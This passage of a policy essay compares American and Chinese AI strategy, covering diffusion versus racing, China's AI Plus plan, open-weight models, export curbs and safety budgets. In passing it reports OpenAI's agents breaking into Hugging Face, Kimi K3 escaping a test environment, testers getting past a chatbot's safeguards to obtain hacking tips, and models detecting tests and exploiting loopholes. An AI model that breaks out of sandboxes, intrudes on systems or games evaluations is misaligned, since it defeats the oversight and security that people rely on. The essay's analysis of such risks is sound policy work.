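In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to train people to use AI across the economy. Microsoft's ranking, in which the United States came 21st for AI use in early 2026, may not contradict this, because it counts how many people use AI rather than what they use it for. A country where most people ask a chatbot for recipes may gain less than one where fewer people use AI to run factories. Victor Seow, another reviewer, asks what counts as successful adoption and who decides. Governments that accept the diffusion framing will need an answer to tell who is ahead.

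### How quickly rivals catch up

A country that invents little can benefit from a technology only if it has access to that technology. In AI, rivals seem to catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind in capability, a figure ChinaTalk used in its analysis of a slowdown. The estimate doesn't measure which country has more chips, earns more from AI or uses it more widely.

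Imitation explains part of this. Judging by ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese labs save four or five months by learning from American ones. Theft could save them more time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, AI companies were generally at the second or third level and were very unlikely to reach the fourth within a few months. A government that stole a company's best model would immediately eliminate most of that company's lead, although it would still need enough chips and expertise to run the model and build on it.

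Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the argument that adding computing power and data improves AI less and less. In that case, the leader has to work harder for each advance than a follower does to copy it. Better algorithms could offset this, but nobody knows whether the gains from those will shrink over time too.

A lead in model quality may not hold customers, either. A chatbot can answer a question equally well however many other people use it, whereas a telephone becomes more useful as more people get one. A business that finds a cheaper or better model can often switch to it. Switching is harder for a customer whose chips, software and records are built around one supplier, and people who want to maximize market share are hoping for this kind of dependence. Wide use can also help the leader improve its AI, as it does in Sytsma's model.

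These commercial points have little bearing on military power. If one country's AI could disable another's defenses, it wouldn't matter how easily businesses could change suppliers.

### When AI does the research

Past technologies are an imperfect guide because they did not improve themselves. Machine tools made parts for better machine tools, and engineers used computers to design better computers, but people supplied the ideas and set the pace. If AI takes over that work, a country with a short lead could use its better AI to extend it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly ask, in their review of Ding's book, whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers. The spread Ding describes is slow largely because people have to learn new skills. If AI agents already have those skills, the country that builds the best agents might also put them to use quickly.

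In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it already had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's figures showed agents doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours that people worked. In June the agents were still doing less than people did.

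OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report published in November, estimates how often agents completed research tasks by themselves:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

March to October is seven months, the same as the estimated gap between American and Chinese models. If a Chinese lab were seven months behind OpenAI here too, its agents would finish the shorter tasks only half as often as OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because Chinese labs seem to be closer in programming than in other skills. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents different tasks. Still, the comparison shows how a lead that sounds short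 could give one country much better research assistants than another.

Whether better assistants lengthen the lead depends on what is holding research back. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Infobae reported that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

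Chips could also become the main limit. Agents can propose many more experiments, but each one needs computing power, which Help Net Security lists among the constraints that may matter more as others ease. A country with slightly worse agents but many more chips might then advance faster than the country with the best agents. China has fewer chips than the United States, so this would help the United States, but the advantage would come from hardware rather than from having the best model first.

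TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that the rise in research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents conduct AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is wise given how much changed at OpenAI between September and November.

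AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which could lengthen a short lead. A widening gap between American and Chinese models would be evidence that this has already happened. A single estimate of seven months shows a gap, but not whether it is growing.

A constant time gap could matter more if AI progress sped up. If American models started improving three times as fast and Chinese labs stayed seven months behind, the difference in ability would be three times as large. But Chinese labs would still reach each level seven months later, so the leader would have a lasting advantage only if it could do something in those seven months that its rival could not later undo.

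### Whether the leader could dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the triple-risk paper with Rendall, doubt that reaching advanced AI first would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI advances through numbered levels, they argue, dominance may require a large lead, such as level 30 against level 15. People who favor racing tend to assume that at some level the leader can dominate even a rival one level behind. Like Bauschard, they also see reason to doubt that better AI would quickly produce more weapons, because progress in robotics has been slow.

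An intelligence explosion, in which each AI system rapidly builds a better one, could produce a difference that large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state can dominate others only if it still controls its own AI, and that very fast, less cautious development makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason not to assume that winning the race is certain to bring dominance, but dominance remains possible because a government might keep control through skill or luck. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would still expect the explosion to favor the leader.

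A rival might also attack the leader's data centers before the lead became decisive, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this danger as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. No state would try to build superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently, since better algorithms will eventually reduce the need for large data centers. If projects also became hard to sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which could lead to nuclear war.

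Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their case with payoffs for a state facing one rival. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then lower two of them because they think a mutual race is more dangerous and winning is less beneficial than those supporters assume.

| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
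| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, a state always does better by racing. In the revised version, it gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore still the better choice for a state with any doubt about its rival. Trust could make a difference only if the payoff from racing alone fell further. If it were 2, for example, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same.

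The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely more on the claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025, they did not think the two countries were racing to AGI. If the rival is undecided, restraint might prevent a race. If it has already decided to race, racing too has the higher revised payoff, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether the state should race, because human extinction might be much worse than defeat.

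### Less reason to gamble

A government that accepts the diffusion framing can treat delay as an ordinary loss. Suppose AI's benefits to a country rise steadily from nothing to 100 a year over 20 years, then stay at 100. Over 30 years they add up to 2,000. Delaying this by six months would lose the country 50, or 2.5% of the total. If an accident made people so wary of AI that the benefits took 24 years to reach 100, the country would lose 200. A six-month delay for safety work would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than 25 percentage points.

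The loss from waiting is probably smaller than in this invented example, because people would keep adopting older models while a new one was being tested. The example also leaves out any catastrophe worse than slow adoption. In the earlier race calculation, by contrast, a country that would gain little from coming second skipped six months of tests.

The freedom to wait also makes safety research more useful. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, testing a model for dangerous abilities achieves little if the developer won't stop when it finds any. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models, half as much if it doubles the speed of development.

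Under the diffusion framing, a government loses less by delaying AI development for safety, but people who accept the framing often also think AI is less dangerous. Someone who expects gradual change may see little risk of losing control of AI, and a government that sees no risk has no reason to delay, even if it would lose little by doing so.

### Reliability, trust and loss of control

If a country benefits from AI only when people use it, that country has a reason to make AI reliable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite safety as a major reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. Their main example is a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed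 doctors with false alarms.

The example supports the idea that a country has to solve safety problems before AI can be useful in hospitals. It also shows that customer pressure has limits, because hospitals were already using the tool when its failures became known. Buyers reward reliability only if they can judge it, so a government that wants AI to spread safely may need to pay for independent tests.

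Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries are competing for the net benefits of AI, meaning its gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well gives them a strategic advantage. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) likewise expects public trust and safety to matter more than speed, and suggests that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use. Both give reasons to expect safety to be an advantage, but neither shows that countries with stricter safety rules have adopted AI faster.

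Reliability is also only part of safety. A hospital can count the sepsis cases that a tool misses, but it can't easily tell whether a model would resist being shut down. A government that spends its whole safety budget on what hospitals and banks ask for could neglect research on loss of control. Neither Webster's marathoners nor the sprinters had AI safety research on their lists, so the diffusion framing alone doesn't explain the omission.

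OpenAI, which is trying to automate AI research, reported that its documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Growth picked up after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. This is one company's own measurement, but it suggests that a frightening incident can increase safety work even at a company whose main aim is to build more capable AI.

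Some people think the imbalance runs the other way. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that people discuss building and aligning AI in great detail but pay little attention to preparing society for it. If so, some extra money for safe adoption would fill a gap. It would reduce research on loss of control only if it came out of the same budget.

### Competing for users

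Companies can have reason to hurry even without a finish line. Investors may not forgive a company that releases its model three months late, even if the delay loses it only three months of sales. The incentive to rush depends largely on whether customers come back. If they switch easily, a late but better model can win them over.

The companies in Gan's model slowed down when a head start was worth less, so evidence that leads are short-lived is also evidence for a calmer race. But a government that pursues market share by tying foreign customers to its country's technology makes a head start more valuable, which gives its companies more reason to release early.

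Developers in Han and colleagues' model were often careful when the prize was distant, partly because others had many chances to catch them skipping precautions. A government that wanted the same caution from real companies would need inspections or disclosure rules good enough to catch those that skipped precautions. It would also have to convince companies that the prize was distant, because American AI companies that expect AGI soon might keep racing regardless of the government's strategy.

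Spreading AI faster can create its own dangers. Two of the catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list don't require any AI system to disobey. In one, competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own institutions. In the other, a series of rapid disruptions weakens society until it can't recover. A country that measured success by how many decisions it had automated would be exposed to both. Jackson's measure is better in this respect because it subtracts the harm.

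### Preparing society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. They criticize those who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and say some of the AI industry's harshest critics make the same assumption. They also criticize those who want to protect existing institutions from change. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

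Kapoor and colleagues call for a wide range of safety defenses, of which alignment is only one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think a country can rely on keeping the models from dangerous people. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense and want to make it central. They have founded a research organization to work on this, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

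Unlike most other kinds of safety investment, resilience needn't slow down AI developers. Better-protected computers would limit the damage from the botnet that Amodei feared, whether the AI behind it was American or Chinese, acting on its own or following a criminal's orders. Even a government that believes in a decisive prize could fund this protection without giving up its lead.

A state that accepts this argument might still spend too little on resilience. Ding observes that policies for spreading technology benefit many people a little, so they attract less organized support than subsidies for one industry. Spending on resilience has the same problem. Reforming institutions also takes time, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that AI is improving faster than institutions change. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, although they object to treating the status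 quo as a goal in itself. Someone who shared their view of institutions but worried more about AI agents attacking computer networks within a year could support both more spending on resilience and slower development of frontier AI.

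## China's AI Plus plan and its open models

The Chinese government officially competes on adoption, so China is the best available test of whether the diffusion framing makes a state invest more in safety. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy is usually called AI Plus, and its official text, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets three deadlines.

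| By | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Broad use of AI in all six fields, with new smart devices and AI agents reaching more than 70% penetration |
| 2030 | More than 90% penetration, with AI a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | A fully developed "intelligent economy and smart society" |

None of these targets concerns how capable Chinese models should be, and the term AGI does not appear in the plan. China could meet all three targets with models less capable than America's.

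The 70% target may also be easier to meet than it looks. The State Council doesn't define penetration, and its examples of new smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and watches. The country might get most of the way to 70% by replacing old phones. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports that the government added AI devices to its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods.

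Most of the plan's measures are ordinary industrial policy, such as public procurement, long-term investment funds, shared datasets and a national network of computing centers. It also calls for AI education at every level, which is close to what Jeffrey Ding's theory recommends. The government has set up more than 30 national pilot bases where companies can test AI and turn the results into standards, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The State Council wants rules that tolerate failed trials. These rules should speed up adoption, but their effect on safety depends on which failures officials tolerate.

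Ministries and local governments have added their own targets. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a plan translated by Georgetown University's CSET, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others. In October 2026 the industry ministry set a target of having AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims to pass 70% penetration in 2026, a year before the rest of the country.

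### What the adoption figures count

At the start of December 2026, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus put AI's penetration of "key industries" at more than 80%. That same week, the industry ministry said just over 30% of large industrial companies used AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026). Both figures could be right if the agencies count different industries or different kinds of use. Neither measures how much work AI does, and officials with targets to meet have a reason to count generously.

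The figures for individual users are clearer. *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI in December 2025. By the middle of 2026, the number of users had passed 700 million, just over half the population. *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (Global Times, 2026) reports that 76% of users used it to answer questions and about a third used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

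China is adopting AI faster in some sectors than in others. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, expects mines, power companies, factories and warehouses to go first because they can measure the benefits. Zhu wants schools, hospitals and government offices to move more carefully. Supporters of the diffusion framing expect this kind of caution, but this is one economist's advice, and the State Council has set the same deadlines for all six fields.

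### Giving models away

AI Plus also aims to gain market share. The State Council wants Chinese open-source projects to gain international influence, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organization for cooperation on AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the organization as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad. The next day Xi called for more open-source AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

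Open-weight models suit companies that are short of chips because customers can run the models on their own hardware, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model has to run it for every customer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese developers have given up revenue by releasing open models but gained users and trust.

Beijing endorsed this strategy after it was already working, but did not design it. Graylin attributes the strategy to competition between companies with different aims. For example, Alibaba released its Qwen models to win customers for its cloud business, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

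The models are popular. By July 2026, users had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to industry ministry figures in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Developers had made more than 180,000 new models from Qwen alone, by Graylin's count. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, were Chinese. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) cites a September report from a Chinese internet agency in which Chinese models held the top six places on a global usage ranking.

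These numbers are poor measures of market share. Ten billion downloads is more than one for every person on Earth, presumably because software often downloads the same model repeatedly. A single download can also serve millions of people. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, often on price, and its ranking leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

Two rich countries with close ties to Washington have built national AI projects on Chinese models. In Japan, Rakuten built its AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 with some government funding. It was the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen.

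Users who run their own copies of Chinese open models depend less on China than buyers of Nvidia chips depend on the United States. Rakuten can keep running its copy of DeepSeek V3 whatever Beijing decides. China could withhold only later versions, although that would matter more each year as the old model fell behind.

### Whether Beijing wants AGI first

Several specialists think China is promoting AI adoption without also trying to build AGI before anyone else. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI as a tool, not to achieve AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. They found that most influential policy advisers considered today's methods a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

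China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities from 2026 to 2030, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China thinks "explore" suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that building ever larger models is the only route. The Chinese term for general artificial intelligence can mean either AI that matches people at nearly everything or just AI that is useful for many purposes.

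Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020. The city published measures to explore new paths to general AI in 2023, and Shanghai started its own program in 2025. That April, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The foundation argues that adoption and frontier research support each other, because adoption brings growth and political legitimacy while research keeps China from depending on foreigners.

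This is a good objection to treating adoption and AGI as alternatives. But the foundation consistently translates the ambiguous term as AGI. Some of its examples also look like ordinary adoption, such as a contest for AI applications that drew more than 120 companies to Inner Mongolia. It claims that AI Plus contains AGI-linked targets, but the plan's numerical targets are for devices and agents.

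The evidence about companies is stronger. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Others in the industry are doubtful. Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance* reports that the investor Kai-Fu Lee asked "What is the grand prize of AGI?" at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke.

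Some Chinese companies therefore hold beliefs much like those of American sprinters, whatever their government thinks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly distinguishes companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which talk about AGI, from policymakers who care more about efficiency and adoption.

Chip shortages make the government's beliefs harder to infer. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations as of October 2026. Asia Times describes China's approach as a response to such constraints. If that is right, Beijing may have chosen to compete on adoption because it could not win a race to build the most advanced AI, and it might change its mind if Chinese factories could make enough good chips. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, which would help with either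 aim.

China could have a secret AGI program that doesn't appear in speeches or published budgets. But a large one would have to take scarce chips from companies that badly want them, which would be hard to hide from the whole industry. Beijing also restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government that thought the AGI race would end in two or three years would probably have accepted them, unless it had another supply for its own project.

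Beijing may not need a secret program. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, the Chinese government pushed domestic companies to match it, and in August 2026 Z.AI said it had. Officials care about frontier AI when they see a specific military or security use for it. But Beijing has set no date for AGI and has been willing to go without some of the best chips available, so it seems more likely to fear falling behind than to expect a single winner.

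### Binding rules and warnings about loss of control

China has regulated AI services for years. The state registers algorithms, requires security assessments and reviews models before companies release them to the public. Many of the rules protect the Communist Party, which requires chatbots to echo its positions and avoid disturbing social stability. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. A month-long review of a model's answers about Chinese politics delays its release but does not reduce the risk of people losing control of it.

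China has no comprehensive AI law, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found no sign that one was imminent. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. The only specific dangers the plan lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. AI Plus adds opaque models, biased algorithms and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One would expect a government that wants people to use AI to list these problems, because they put users off.

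Other official Chinese documents also discuss loss of control. In 2024 a safety framework prepared under the country's internet regulator warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control to its principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and the 2026 version noted that AI was getting better at deception. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing AI development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes a China specialist who considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

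These texts show that senior people in Beijing know the argument about loss of control, but their priorities may lie elsewhere. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, state security minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI's dangers in September 2026 that put social stability first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention extinction. The frameworks are also only guidance, while the rules on content and registration are binding. And rules for services offered to the public would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, where self-improving AI would first appear.

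AI Plus could also add to the danger of handing too many decisions to AI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised. The State Council wants AI agents in government offices, policing and disaster response, and it measures success partly by how widely people use them. It asks for a "safe, steady, and orderly" approach in government but gives no test for when an agent is safe enough.

### What Chinese developers do about severe risks

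Anthropic noted that few leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluation results by 2025. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several labs were taking precautions against cyberattacks by late 2026. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

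Ding and Anderson give no test results, so how much safer the models became is unclear. The companies had reason to worry. Security researchers had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not attack anyone. China's government had also just proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack vital infrastructure. Z.AI's review came before that proposal, so government pressure can't fully explain the companies' safety work.

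Caution in China about cyberattacks has not clearly extended to the risk of losing control of AI. Some engineers at Chinese labs told reporters that an existential threat seemed distant because their models were still behind America's. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks people at American labs may see more dangerous things. If so, Chinese developers may become more worried as their models improve, even if their government's strategy stays the same.

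### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can fix a dangerous flaw in a hosted model or shut the service down. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that the company can do neither once it has released the model's weights, because copies remain on other people's computers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and Chinese regulators have little power over a foreign company that runs it on its own servers.

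Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. They can, for example, leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data, so that users have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method removes the risk completely.

Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform used Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 to investigate, after more restricted American models proved less useful. This benefit doesn't require every future model to be open, since a developer could give vetted defenders access to a dangerous model without publishing it.

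In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed licenses for exporting the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need to meet only one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
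- It ranks among the world's top 10 on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Protecting Chinese industry is at least as likely a motive. The draft export curbs also cover solar panels and gene therapies, and ChinaTalk describes the rules on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property.

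The proposed rules might not stop many releases. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the ministry promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, including automatic licenses, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply. In the short run, the proposal may reduce safety. ChinaTalk points out that it exempts technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rules take effect.

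China would lose foreign users under a stricter system, and its market-share strategy is meant to attract them. If officials grant nearly every license, they will seem to value those users more than the ability to withhold a dangerous model. If they sometimes refuse, the reasons they give should show whether they were worried about safety or about competitors.

### More safety or a different kind

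A country that competes on adoption should be able to accept delays without losing much. China accepts them for services, where companies must wait for state approval. It has been less willing to accept them at the frontier, where it has behaved more like its rival. In September 2026, officials defended the pace of Chinese AI development and wanted domestic labs to catch up with Mythos as soon as possible.

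The diffusion framing may not have caused the stricter rules on services either. A one-party state would probably censor chatbots whatever it believed about the AI race, just as it censored the internet before chatbots existed. Rules about hallucinations, bias and privacy fit the framing better, since they make AI more useful to the people who are supposed to adopt it. China's record therefore supports the claim that a state focused on diffusion invests in different kinds of safety. It is much weaker evidence that such a state invests more overall, because showing that would require comparing budgets as well as rules.

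Companies seem to work on severe risks once their models are capable enough to pose them. Chinese companies started limiting their models' hacking abilities after the models had become good at hacking. American companies had already restricted their most capable systems for the same reason, while their government talked about winning a race. Z.AI has promised billions of dollars, the most of any Chinese company so far, for what Tang calls "extreme safety governance", which includes research into how AI makes decisions. It made that promise while starting a two-year project to build AI that improves itself.

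## What governments and companies spend on safety

If Z.AI, a Chinese company, spends the billions of dollars it has promised for safety, it will spend far more than the American and British governments give the offices that test frontier models. Fairly good figures exist for a few small public bodies, but most developers haven't named a sum, so very little is known about spending at the companies, where most safety research probably takes place.

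Congress gave the main American testing body the same amount every year, even as talk of winning the AI race grew louder in Washington, and the Trump administration then asked for more. These figures don't fit the worry that racing reduces spending on safety. Officials instead changed the body's job, its leadership and its freedom to publish.

### Small budgets for testing

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and changed the name again in 2026 to include "Super Intelligence". The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its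 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The British AI Security Institute received £66 million, or about $88 million, in the 2025–26 financial year, according to spending plans from DSIT (2025), the government's science and technology department. The institute also lists more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. That access probably makes its real resources larger than £66 million.

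Journalists disagree about how much larger the British budget is, mostly because of the American loan. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American center's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, which matches $10 million against the £60 million that Britain planned for 2026–27. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, which matches £66 million against $15 million. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

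Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Their budgets would be hard to compare even if each published one, because the bodies do different jobs. China's counterpart is a network of existing universities and institutes, which pay their own researchers. The EU's AI Office enforces the bloc's AI law and promotes AI use, so only part of its budget pays for safety.

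Nonprofits also do some of the testing. Scott Alexander guessed in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had a budget of $5 million a year and that a similar group, Apollo Research, had $15 million. Total charitable giving would be harder to work out, since the same donors often pay for technical research, policy work and journalism. Coefficient Giving, for example, is a large funder of AI safety work and the main funder of the publication Transformer.

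The American government spends far more on promoting AI than on making it safe. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

| Spending | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing center | $10 million a year, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Money from Congress, without the loan | FedScoop |
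| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million, 2025–26 | Government funding, probably without access to public computers | DSIT |
| METR and Apollo Research | $5 million and $15 million a year | Guesses at their whole budgets | Astral Codex Ten |
| US federal AI research | $3.3 billion, fiscal 2025 | All AI research and development, which may include some safety work | Webster |
| US pledge for AI in science | $5 billion, July 2026 | AI for government-backed research | Kovac |
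| US private investment in AI | $109 billion, 2024 | All private investment, including any safety work it pays for | Webster |

For every dollar that Congress gave the testing center in 2024, private investors put almost $11,000 into American AI. The ratio shows how much technology a few dozen government employees have to keep up with. It is a poor measure of the share of AI spending that goes to safety, because it compares one small office with a whole industry.

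### Why the company figures are poor

Companies describe their safety work more readily than they disclose its cost. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These set out how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A company can write a thorough framework without revealing how many people or chips it will assign to the work.

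The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to align superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, resigned and complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI's more recent figure, a 77% rise in documented weeks of safety and alignment work during 2026, measures growth, not safety's share of the company's research. If the rest of that research also grew by 77%, safety's share would be the same in September as in January.

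Even a company that wanted to disclose everything would have trouble deciding what to count as safety spending. Suppose an engineer stops a coding agent from deleting customers' files without permission. This makes the agent safer, but it also makes it a better product that the company can sell for more. Counting such work would include a lot of ordinary product development in the total, while excluding it would leave out work that might also help prevent a loss of control.

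The British institute's tests raise the same problem. Its staff recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, The Indian Express reports. The institute reports such flaws to the developer, which tries to fix them. The government pays for the testing and the company for the fixes, but neither sum necessarily appears in the company's accounts as safety spending.

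Spending is also an unreliable measure of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore double its testing budget over two years and know less than before about how its model will behave.

### The American center after the change of president

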